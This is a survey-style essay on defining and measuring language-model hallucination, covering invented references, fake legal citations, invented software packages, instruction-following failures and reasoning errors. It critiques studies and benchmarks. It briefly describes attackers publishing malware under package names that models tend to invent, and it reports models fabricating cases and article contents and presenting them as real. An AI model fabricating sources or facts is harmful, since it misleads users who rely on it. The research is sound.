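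The package and the meeting are both fabrications in the sense that neither exists, but one has a source in the training data and the other apparently does not. Classifying errors by whether they have a source in the training data therefore gives different results from classifying them by whether the thing described exists. Someone who reads only the output cannot tell which fabrication has a source.

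Hardly anyone outside the developer can apply the training-data test. Ravichander and colleagues traced package names from eight models, but only OLMo came with its training data. For the Llama and OpenAI models, they instead searched C4 and OpenWebText respectively, which are public collections of web text. They found 13 of GPT-4's 25 invented names in OpenWebText, but the real training data could contain more or fewer. Even with the right data, a search for particular words can miss a fact that the text only implies, and finding the words doesn't prove that they caused the error.

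The source of a false statement also makes little difference to the person who relies on it. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case is in the same trouble whether the model made up the name or took it from a blog. Bang and colleagues want to measure this harm under another name. That makes some sense when information is merely out of date. A user who knows when a model's training ended can expect it to miss later events, but has no similar warning of an invented bookstore.

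The distinction is useful to a developer who can inspect the data, because a false claim copied from the data needs a different fix from one with no source there. It has a serious weakness as a definition for published hallucination rates, because most readers could not check whether those rates are right.

### Invented references in scholarly papers

References are convenient for measuring fabrication because each one names a work that either exists or does not. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post research before journals review it, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

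The researchers checked only the titles of the references. Software compared each title with two large catalogues and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, and after a second attempt at reading the titles, 1.54% remained unmatched. The researchers searched for these in Google Scholar.

Some real works still fail such a search, and human authors also get titles wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the share of unmatched titles before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. They did not classify individual references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

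Language models are the likely main cause of the excess, because fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched titles, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same held for individual papers. An excess could also have other causes, such as a growing number of publications that the catalogues miss. The false references were spread thinly over many papers. Review did not remove most of them, as the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references.

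The method has a blind spot, since it ignores authors. The computing education reference with a real title and the wrong authors would pass.

Another large study found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues verified about 97 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. They checked only references with a standard identifier, which excludes any invented reference without one. They also counted individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from an excess. Both studies found that fabricated references are becoming more common. Topaz and colleagues found one in every 2,828 papers in 2023 and in one of every 277 in early 2026.

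When fabricated references are rare, even a small fault in the checking software can produce more false positives than there are real fabrications. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a 17% rate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research. A second check, using the papers' source files directly, put the rate at about 0.14%. Most of the "phantom" references had come from errors in extracting and classifying real ones.

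References are fabricated far more often when models are asked for them directly than in published papers. Most references in a published paper are real, and some authors check what a model suggests. In the biomedical study of 26 models without web search, five models from 2026 gave fabricated references in 35.3% of responses, and 31.8% of responses were correct in every detail checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study but answered only about half the time.

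### Invented cases and real cases that do not help

The best-known fabrications are the fake court decisions cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted apparent copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Searching for a fabricated source and not finding it normally exposes the fabrication, but here the lawyers could produce the missing text. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

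Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. The database records each type of error separately. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

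*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases in November 2026. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, though the latest counts may still rise as more decisions come to light. In June, Liu and colleagues had described hallucinated citations in filings as growing steadily, based partly on a cumulative count, which can only go up. Neither set of numbers is a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many fake citations courts missed.

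Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case. The hallucination rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. These rates are lower limits because they exclude citations to real cases that don't support the point being made.

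*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, and assessed separately whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial*, explains that the researchers count an answer as a hallucination if it describes the law wrongly, or if it describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it, which they call misgrounded. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries by this standard. The products have changed since, so these numbers may not describe current versions.

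A misgrounded answer fits neither half of this section's distinction very well. It makes a true statement about the law and cites a case that exists, but it falsely claims, often only by implication, that the case supports the statement. That is best treated as a separate claim, which makes the fault a factual error about the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) also requires the source to carry enough authority, since a blog post or a dissenting opinion can't establish what a statute can.

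*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains to lawyers that each fault takes a different check. A free lookup tool shows whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to learn whether it supports the point. Finding out whether a later court has overturned it requires a citator, a service that tracks what happened to decisions afterwards. Citing an overturned case resembles the outdated answer about the Olympics, because the case is real and the description of it may once have been correct.

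AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases. It found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged passages that were actually wrong, was 55.0%, implying that about six in ten of the passages it flagged were false alarms.

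### Invented software packages

Programs often rely on packages, bundles of code that other people have published. A model that writes a program may name a package that does not exist. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under them, since anyone can register an unused name. A programmer who follows the model's instructions then installs the malicious code.

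*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. The models hallucinated between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers. In a 2024 study, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The one open model in the new test did about as well as the others.

Churilov's counting rules are unusually strict. A name counts as absent only if two separate checks of the live registry fail to find it, and fail again at least 12 hours later. The count excludes placeholders, names that a registry would reject, and correct import names that differ from the package's name. For instance, Python programmers install the package opencv-python but write "import cv2" to use it. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such names as hallucinations and relied on old lists of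 packages. Correcting both problems lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

Under these rules, a few of the package names that Ravichander and colleagues traced and classed as Type B errors may not have been errors. Their examples for GPT-4 include "win32com", which is the correct import name for part of a real package, pywin32. Others, such as "your_module", are plainly placeholders for the user to replace. Ravichander and colleagues do mention that some of the packages have a different name in the registry.

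### Awkward cases

A fabricated package name can also become real later. About 1% of the names invented by the models in Churilov's study belonged to registered packages six months later, and one of those packages contained malware. Someone checking today would find these packages, but Churilov still counts the names as hallucinated because the packages did not exist when the models named them. That rule makes sense for studying how a model behaves. For a user, the fact that a package now exists does not make it safe to install.

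A model may also invent something that happens to be true. Suppose that Hong Kong did have a bookstore called Storyhouse, which the web search missed, and that it held the unique collection of novels one model's reply described. The reply would pass a fact-check, although the model had no basis for it. Bang and colleagues' definition would still count it as a hallucination if the training data contained nothing of the kind. This is the strongest argument for their approach, since it covers lucky guesses that a fact-check misses. But a single true reply looks the same whether it came from the training data or a guess. An outsider can find out only by asking many similar questions, because most guesses will be wrong.

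Fiction is an easier case because a user who asks for a story wants invented people and events, and the story does not present them as fact. Ravichander and colleagues leave creative tasks out of their benchmark, and Bang and colleagues note that invention can be good in fiction. Classification is harder when a story is used outside a creative setting. In April 2023, a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a request accompanied by a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The request was inadmissible in any case, and the court found bad faith. Charlotin's database lists the fable as a fabricated submission. But ChatGPT had apparently done what its user wanted, and a fable is not meant to be taken as fact, so it is hard to call this one a hallucination.

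Some claims cannot be checked against the available records, and researchers classify them differently. Huang and colleagues treat an unverifiable claim as a kind of fabrication. Bang and colleagues count an unverifiable answer as a hallucination in their short-question test because every question in it has a known answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts unverifiable citations separately from fabricated ones. Under its plainest prompts, the study found a fabrication rate of 17.87% for legal questions, the lowest of any subject. But legal citations were also unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. Law's fabrication rate is therefore low partly because the study excludes unverifiable citations from it, and including them would raise the rate far more for law than for academic work.

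## Failure to follow instructions

The clinic's user asked for a sentence in Spanish, but one of the five faulty replies was a correct sentence in English. Huang and colleagues count this as a hallucination because their definition of faithfulness includes following the user's instructions. Other researchers have since based formal definitions, a benchmark and a public ranking on the same idea.

### One unmet requirement

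The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, has one of the widest formal definitions. For any query q there is a set of acceptable replies, and a reply outside that set is a hallucination. A reply can fall outside it by getting facts wrong, by contradicting itself or by not following instructions. For the last of these, Li and colleagues write I(q) for all the instructions in the query, including implied ones. A reply r is then a "faithfulness hallucination" if

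there is an instruction i in I(q) that r does not satisfy.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks when Joe Biden took office as US president and which opponent he had defeated. The model answers only that Biden took office on January 20, 2021. The date is correct, but the reply meets just one of the query's two requirements, so it counts as a hallucination. Li and colleagues consider it milder than a reply that meets neither, although their rule doesn't distinguish degrees of hallucination. Read literally, the rule also applies to a model that gives the date and admits that it doesn't know the opponent.

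The survey's introduction defines hallucination more narrowly, as plausible responses that are "factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected". The Biden reply is accurate and connected to the question, so it does not seem to qualify. A second version of the formal rule splits the reply into single statements and checks whether each requirement is met by at least one of them. That works for a missing name, but not for a requirement about form. "The clinic grew by 25%" makes the same statement in English and in Spanish, so no statement could meet the requirement to write in Spanish.

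A ranking of 37 models shows how much the wider definition can affect a score. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) ranks models by the average of a factual score and a "faithful" score. Omitted requirements, additions beyond the prompt and formatting errors count as faithful hallucinations. OpenAI's o3 came sixth, with 49 for facts and 100 for faithfulness, but 13 models had better factual scores, so its rank is a poor guide to how well it avoids false statements. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for facts, at 52, but shared 20th place because it scored only 68 for faithfulness.

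Instruction following explains only part of that difference, because the faithful score also includes questions about whether a supplied text supports a statement. The instruction questions are simple. One sample in HKU Business School's *Hallucination* asks for a paragraph describing the sky without the word "sky". The failing example describes clouds and a sunset well enough and says nothing false, but it has birds "sweep through the sky".

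Translation can change whether a response passes such a test. In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, the study behind the ranking, Jiang, Lu and colleagues evaluated the models in a Chinese-language context. Another sample question asks for an essay that uses the word "trees" exactly three times, and the English version of the failing example meets that requirement.

### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the category. It breaks a query into "intent constraints", short statements that each express one requirement. "Intent hallucination" occurs when the model responds as if the query contained a different set of constraints.

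A model can fail to follow instructions by omission or by misinterpretation. In an omission, the model ignores a constraint in the query. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for three European explorers who had sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan first and described him as originally from Portugal. In a misinterpretation, the model responds to something that is not in the query. For example, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model summarizes an article anyway.

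Hao and colleagues treat omissions like the Magellan answer as factually accurate, but this is a questionable example because Magellan died in the Philippines partway through the voyage and did not complete the trip around the world. More generally, putting a name on a list implies that the person meets the list's conditions. The sentence about Magellan's origins is true, but his place on the list implies something false, just as citing a real legal case can falsely imply that it supports a point.

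To measure intent hallucination, Hao and colleagues have a language model extract the constraints from the query and sort them into three classes. Location, time, subject and action are mandatory and have a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities are important, with a weight of 2, and anything else is optional, with a weight of 1. The model then judges whether the reply satisfies each constraint, yes or no. The Constraint Score is

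10 × (total weight of satisfied constraints) ÷ (total weight of all constraints).

The clinic request could break down as follows.

| Constraint | Class | Weight | English reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the growth rate | Mandatory | 3 | Satisfied |
| For the clinic | Mandatory | 3 | Satisfied |
| From March to April | Mandatory | 3 | Satisfied |
| In one sentence | Important | 2 | Satisfied |
| In Spanish | Important | 2 | Not satisfied |
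| Cite a study, if the model can identify one | Optional | 1 | Satisfied |

The weights total 14, and the English reply earns 12, so it scores 10 × 12 ÷ 14, or about 8.6. Hao and colleagues describe scores of 9 and above as strong adherence and scores of 7 to 8 as partial, so 8.6 falls between the two. A reader who knows only Spanish would rate the reply much lower.

The reply with the invented study would probably score higher. It is in Spanish, has the right percentage and cites what looks like a study, so it would get a perfect 10 unless the judging model checked whether the study exists. The score also misses some failures that its own definition includes. Adding a date for the World Health Organization is a misinterpretation, because the query never mentioned the organization. But the formula only adds up the constraints a reply satisfies, so it can't deduct points for an addition.

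Hao and colleagues compared a language model's Constraint Scores with human grades for 1,000 replies. On the ten-point scale, the scores had a mean squared error of 0.50, against 4.72 for a language model that rated how well each reply addressed the query. But the human graders also calculated a Constraint Score by working through the list of constraints, so the comparison shows that a language model can apply this scoring method much as people do. Testing whether the method captures what users care about would require graders who judged the replies in their own way.

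### What the FaithQA benchmark measured

The same researchers built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 problems, and tested seven models from 2024 on random samples of 150 questions per category. A reply counts as perfect if its Constraint Score is 10. The table includes GPT-4o's results and the best result on each task.

| Task | Problems | GPT-4o, perfect replies | Best model, perfect replies |
|---|---|---|---|
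| Fact questions with several conditions | 3,000 | 49% | 57% (Llama 3 70B) |
| Stories | 1,000 | 38% | 38% (GPT-4o) |
| Poems | 1,000 | 40% | 60% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Evaluating a response, with one input missing | 3,210 | 9% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Relating three articles, with one missing | 5,929 | 12% | 22% (Mistral 7B) |
| Summarizing three articles, with one missing | 5,929 | 6% | 11% (Mistral 7B) |

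These results are now old, and Hao and colleagues did not include any of the reasoning models that were appearing at the time. The 9% figure for GPT-4o is also uncertain, because a breakdown in the appendix that seems to cover the response-evaluation task gives an average of about 25%. One sample request is impossible to meet if taken literally. It asks for a poem with exactly seven words in each line, each word ending in a different vowel from A, E, I, O and U, but there are only five vowels for the seven words.

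Hao and colleagues conclude that models do worse as the number of constraints grows. Most, but not all, of their comparisons support this. On technology questions, GPT-4o gave perfect replies to 42% of the easier questions, which had up to four constraints, and 53% of the harder ones. On culture questions, Llama 3 70B gave perfect replies to 48% of the easier questions and 66% of the harder ones.

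The missing-document tasks make up three quarters of the benchmark and had the worst results, but they are not clearly about following instructions. If a user asks for a comparison of three articles but supplies only two, the model cannot carry out the request and should point out the gap. If it makes up the contents of the third article instead, that is a fabrication in the same sense as the invented study. In one breakdown by topic, invention accounted for 81% to 95% of GPT-4o's faulty replies. A table in the paper's appendix labels these tasks "Major Fabrication".

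Other replies to the same tasks don't present invented material as real. When Hao and colleagues removed the query that a response was supposed to answer, GPT-4o sometimes changed the task and judged how well the response summarized the article. In other cases, a model made up an article but said it was hypothetical. That still isn't what the user asked for, but it wouldn't mislead a careful reader. An overall rate of intent hallucination therefore combines fabrications with replies to a slightly different question, and the average Constraint Score makes both hard to see. GPT-4o averaged 7.6 out of 10 on the summaries, although only 6% of them were perfect.

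For the fact questions, Hao and colleagues report a "Factual Verifiable Hallucination Rate", which they define as the share of hallucinated replies that turn out to be factually accurate. This should show how many of the faulty replies contained only true statements. But they interpret a lower rate in larger models as a sign that fact-checking catches fewer of those models' hallucinations. By their definition, a lower rate means that fewer of the faulty replies are accurate, so a fact-check should catch more of them.

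The two readings give very different results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a rate of 14.1% on the harder technology questions. About 86% of its instruction failures also contained a factual error by the definition, but only about 14% did by the researchers' interpretation. The interpretation fits the expectation that small models make more factual errors, since Llama 3 8B had a rate of 97.6% on the same questions. However, the definition appears twice in the paper, and the results table marks higher values as better. Until someone settles which reading is right, the figure can't show how often a reply that fails to follow instructions is otherwise true.

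### Newer tests

The category still appears in newer work, though sometimes only by name. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) defines "instruction hallucination" as a failure to meet explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a format, a length limit or a ban on certain content. The study compares six methods of detecting hallucinations, using 600 replies from four small models to questions from TruthfulQA and two other question sets. Software labels each reply by comparing it with an answer key. The labels don't record format, so a correct answer in the wrong format would not count as an instruction hallucination. The reported rates, from 2.5% to 93% depending on the question set, are rates of wrong answers.

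*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) measured failures to follow instructions separately from hallucinations. The researchers work at Yellow.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and took 600 queries from its internal benchmark. They gave 13 models the role of a support agent, with rules about tone, format and permitted topics, and passages to answer from. A separate run of Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 13 models, counted the broken rules and marked a reply as hallucinated if it added information that the passages did not support.

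The models broke between 660 and 1,330 rules, or roughly one to two per reply, but they hallucinated in only 3% to 9% of replies. The two measures also ranked models differently:

| Model | Broken rules in 600 replies | Hallucinated replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 1,094 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 8% |

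GPT-4.1 broke fewer rules than GPT-4o but hallucinated more often. A company that cares most about avoiding unsupported claims would choose GPT-4o, while one that cares most about its style guide would choose GPT-4.1. A single rate combining both kinds of error would be of little use to either company.

The counts are less reliable than they look. Tripathi and colleagues define a correct reply as one that is accurate and follows all the instructions, and they rate 88% of GPT-5's replies as correct. By that definition, the other 72 replies would contain all 660 broken rules, or about nine each. More likely, the judge rated many replies as correct even though they broke a rule. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of replies followed every instruction, although the separate hallucination figures don't depend on that.

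A third study, *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026), looked at instructions that change what a word or symbol means. It used 30 short prompts about logic and digital circuits. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One prompt redefined AB to mean "A or B" and asked for the simplest form of AB + A′B. The expression simplifies to B under the usual definition, but under the new one it is always true, because it joins A and not A with "or". ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used the definition in the prompt. On another prompt, Claude made the same kind of mistake, applying the standard definition of a logic gate that the prompt had redefined.

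Thota and colleagues call this "semantic override". Judging from their accuracy figures, seven prompts tested it, and the three models failed four times in 21 attempts. Overall accuracy was 90% for Claude and ChatGPT and 80% for Gemini. The full test is small enough that one answer changes a model's overall score by more than three percentage points. The published list of failures also includes eight wrong answers for Gemini, but 80% accuracy would mean six.

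Some of those failures are debatable. All three models assumed that a 1 on a circuit's reset input would reset it, which is a common convention. The researchers marked them wrong for not pointing out that the prompt left this open, though the user had not told the models to ask questions.

The paper's title calls these errors hallucinations, but according to its text, many of them are "not best characterized as random hallucinations" because the models make them systematically. They resemble the Holmes case, in which the passage gave an address and the model answered from its weights instead. A definition in the prompt is information as well as an instruction, so the answer B contradicts something the user supplied. It would count as an intrinsic hallucination under the older definition from summarization research, so no new category for instructions is needed.

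### Whether these failures belong

The argument for counting instruction failures as hallucinations is that instructions are part of the prompt. A summarizer hallucinates if it contradicts the article in its prompt. If faithfulness means agreement with everything the user supplied, it seems arbitrary to check the summary against the article but not against the request. This argument is strongest when the ignored instruction carries information, such as a new definition for a symbol. It is also strong when the reply implies that a condition was met. If a user asks for explorers born in one country and the list includes some born elsewhere, someone who trusts the list will believe something false about where they were born.

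The argument is weaker for the English sentence about the clinic. An instruction to write in Spanish is neither true nor false, so the English sentence does not contradict it the way 320 patients contradicts the note. The sentence also makes no false claim, even by implication, since nobody would read it and believe it was Spanish. Ji and colleagues compared faulty machine text to a hallucination partly because readers do not easily notice the fault, but they would notice this one at once. Readers can more easily overlook a response that ignores one condition of a long request, so this objection does not apply equally to every instruction failure.

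The English sentence would be misleading if every answer implied "this is what you asked for", but then every unsatisfactory answer would be a hallucination, including one that is too long or too informal. Li and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they also count implied instructions.

Opponents can also point out that instruction following already has its own name and tests. The best known test is IFEval, which Tripathi and colleagues describe as covering 25 types of verifiable instruction, such as word counts and required keywords. A program can check many of these without using facts about the world.

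Having a separate test for instruction following doesn't settle whether these failures are hallucinations, because some researchers use the same test to measure hallucination. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) includes IFEval in its faithfulness score, along with MemoTrap, which checks whether a model follows a prompt instead of completing a memorized phrase. The more recent PRISM benchmark also counts instruction-following errors as hallucinations, but one proposed general definition leaves them out.

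The leaderboard's results are a reason to keep the faithfulness and factuality scores separate, whatever they are called. Hong and colleagues compared models before and after further training to follow instructions. After this training, Mistral 7B scored 4.6 points higher on faithfulness but 4.7 points lower on factuality, so an average of the two would have shown almost no change.

People who include instruction failures count all five clinic replies as hallucinations. People who exclude them count at most four, because they leave out the English sentence. Whether they count the 20% growth rate depends on how they treat reasoning errors. The two sides would also disagree about a Spanish sentence that said only that the clinic had grown, because it would be true but leave out the percentage.

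## Reasoning errors

The reply that put the clinic's growth at 20% used the correct patient numbers but divided by the wrong one. It contained no fabrication and followed the instructions. Most people would call that a mistake, but OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023) refers to "logical mistakes, often called hallucinations".

OpenAI announced a way to train reward models, which are programs that score solutions to maths problems. A reward model can learn from the final answer alone or from a judgment of every step. The full paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), compares the two methods. People labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Each reward model then chose among 1,860 solutions per problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems,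 compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers.

The seven people who wrote the announcement also co-wrote the paper, but the paper uses "hallucination" more narrowly, for facts that a model invents when it is uncertain. The labels don't separate the two senses, because a negative label covers any incorrect or unreasonable step, whether the model made up a theorem or got a subtraction wrong.

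Huang and colleagues' example of a logical inconsistency, in which a model goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3, is similarly ambiguous. The answer contradicts the previous line, since 2 × 3 is 6, but "8 ÷ 2 = 3" is also false by itself. Huang and colleagues classify the mistake under faithfulness. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) labels mistakes like 7 × 8 = 54 as factual errors and has a separate label for steps whose main fault is a conflict with earlier text.

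A model can make a bad inference without contradicting its premises. Suppose it reads that all the clinic's nurses speak Spanish and that Ana speaks Spanish, and concludes that Ana is a nurse. The premises neither support this conclusion nor rule it out, so it resembles an extrinsic hallucination.

Wider definitions include the Ana example. Li and colleagues count any response that is not logically coherent, whether or not its facts are correct, but they also include responses that skip steps or drift off topic. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "logic-based hallucination" for unreliable conclusions drawn from facts that may be correct, and does not limit the term to errors of formal logic. *LAAF* (2026), a review of hallucination studies, lists logical inconsistency as one of five recurring types but gives no overall frequency for any type because the studies'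 definitions are incompatible.

### Three ways for reasoning to fail

"Reasoning hallucination" can refer to at least three faults. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, separates them because each needs a different repair. The clinic's note, with 240 patients in March and 300 in April, can illustrate all three.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
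|---|---|---|
| A false step | Divides 60 by 300 and gets 20% | Redo the step |
| A false fact introduced during reasoning | Takes April's figure as 320 and correctly calculates 33% | Go back to the source |
| A final answer that contradicts the reasoning | Works out 25%, then reports 20% | Compare the answer with the working |

In one of the survey's examples, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder of 1024 as 29, but the correct remainder is 1 because 33 × 31 is 1023. It made three more errors of the same kind, multiplied the wrong remainders together and answered 27 instead of 3. The answer agrees with the working, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

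Another model, working on a multiple-choice puzzle about a two-digit number, correctly showed that either of two pairs of clues was enough to identify the number as 43. It then misjudged a third pair and chose an option that conflicted with its own correct results. Correcting the misjudgment would not by itself correct the choice.

For false facts, Yu and colleagues cite Heyman and Zylberberg's study of graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. Models sometimes invented links and then reasoned coherently about the wrong graph. In the study's title, "Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features", the hallucination is the invented feature and the reasoning error is its result. An invented link misstates what the user supplied, so the older definition of hallucination already covers it.

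People can tell these faults apart fairly well when they see the full working. Two members of Yu and colleagues' laboratory independently labelled 48 cases and agreed on the location of the first error in 41. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences.

Users often can't see a model's full reasoning, because some companies show only a summary or none of it. Someone who sees only the answer 27 can recalculate and find that it is wrong, but can't tell which fault produced it. Even when the full reasoning is displayed, it is text that the model generated and may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a conflict between the working and the answer shows only that two pieces of text disagree.

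### PRISM: sorting the questions in advance

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 9,448 questions in 65 sub-tasks. It sorts the questions in advance by the kind of failure each should provoke, so a wrong answer can be classified without inspecting the model's working.

| Kind of failure | Definition | How the questions isolate it | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model lacks the information | They ask about invented things, private matters, specialist topics or news from March to November 2025 | 2,078 |
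| Wrong knowledge | What the model has learned is incorrect or out of date | They use popular misconceptions and people who share a name | 1,933 |
| Reasoning error | The model has the facts but fails to combine them | They supply the premises, as in contest maths, logic and coding problems | 2,995 |
| Instruction-following error | The model has the knowledge and reasoning ability but breaks an explicit requirement | They set formats, lengths, languages or several conditions at once | 2,442 |

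Wu and colleagues started with 33,334 candidate questions. Language models found evidence for each answer, assigned each question to one kind of failure, and removed questions that seemed to test several at once. Eighty experts then reviewed the rest in two panels. The panel for reasoning and instructions checked that a solver could complete the chain of reasoning from the question itself.

The researchers tested 24 models, the newest from late 2025. The table gives the rates for five of them, in percent.

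| Model | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 25.5 | 54.5 | 23.4 | 29.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average of all 24 models, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of reasoning errors. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning questions produced the highest of the four rates. The rates depend partly on how hard the researchers made each set of questions, so they don't show that reasoning errors are the most common kind in ordinary use.

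Wu and colleagues call all these figures hallucination rates, but calculate them as 100 minus the model's score. On questions with a fixed answer, this is the share of wrong answers. On open-ended tasks, a language model grades each reply from 0 to 5. A model whose summaries all earned 4 would therefore have a hallucination rate of 20%, even if none contained a false statement or a bad inference.

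This especially affects the reasoning results. Of the 2,995 reasoning questions, 1,117 require the model to summarize a text, simplify one or extract information from a dialogue. Summarization researchers would call a contradiction between a summary and its source text an intrinsic hallucination, but PRISM counts it as a reasoning error.

The questions also separate the causes of wrong answers less clearly than their labels suggest. When a question supplies the premises, a model can't fail because it doesn't know them, but it can still misread them or invent another, as the models did with the coloured graphs. A contest problem may also need a theorem that the question doesn't state. And 300 of the instruction questions involve mathematical reasoning, so a wrong answer to one of them could come from faulty reasoning or from failure to follow the instruction.

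Wu and colleagues also asked whether reducing one kind of error increases another. They compared the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to follow instructions and with one trained on worked solutions to school maths problems. These are the error rates in percent:

| Questions | Basic model | Trained on instructions | Trained on maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
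| Wrong knowledge | 43.2 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Instructions | 35.3 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Maths reasoning | 95.0 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

The maths training reduced maths errors by about 6 percentage points but increased the other three rates by 18 to 27 points. Wu and colleagues also see a trade-off in the instruction training, but it increased maths errors by only 0.2 points, too little to support that conclusion. The maths training had a large effect, but the result comes from one small model trained on one narrow set of problems. Training on any set that narrow might have damaged the model's other abilities, whether or not it taught reasoning.

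### HalluGuard and wrong answers in maths

*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into data-driven ones, which come from flawed or missing knowledge, and reasoning-driven ones, which come from failures while the model is producing its answer. On a benchmark of written instructions called Natural, it attributes 88.9% of 3,499 errors to logical missteps and the remaining 11.1% to factual inaccuracies. Some replies on such a benchmark probably fail by ignoring the instruction, but the scheme has no separate category for them, which may partly explain the large share of logical missteps.

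The same researchers report 1,985 wrong solutions on MATH-500, of which 1,946 had reasoning errors and 19 had factual flaws. Those counts add up to 1,965, not 1,985. Their percentages, 98.1% and 1.9%, imply about 38 factual flaws, so the 19 is probably a mistake. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, which Lightman and colleagues had set aside for testing, so the wrong solutions must include multiple attempts at the same problem. The total alone therefore does not give an error rate. The main result holds either way, because reasoning errors make up at least 98% of the total.

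A bigger difficulty is that the mathematical definition of a reasoning-driven hallucination does not match these counts. Zeng and colleagues represent each reply as a point in a space of meanings, so that they can measure how far apart two replies are. They then divide the error into two parts:

distance from the right answer to the reply ≤ distance from the right answer to the model's average reply + distance from the average reply to this reply

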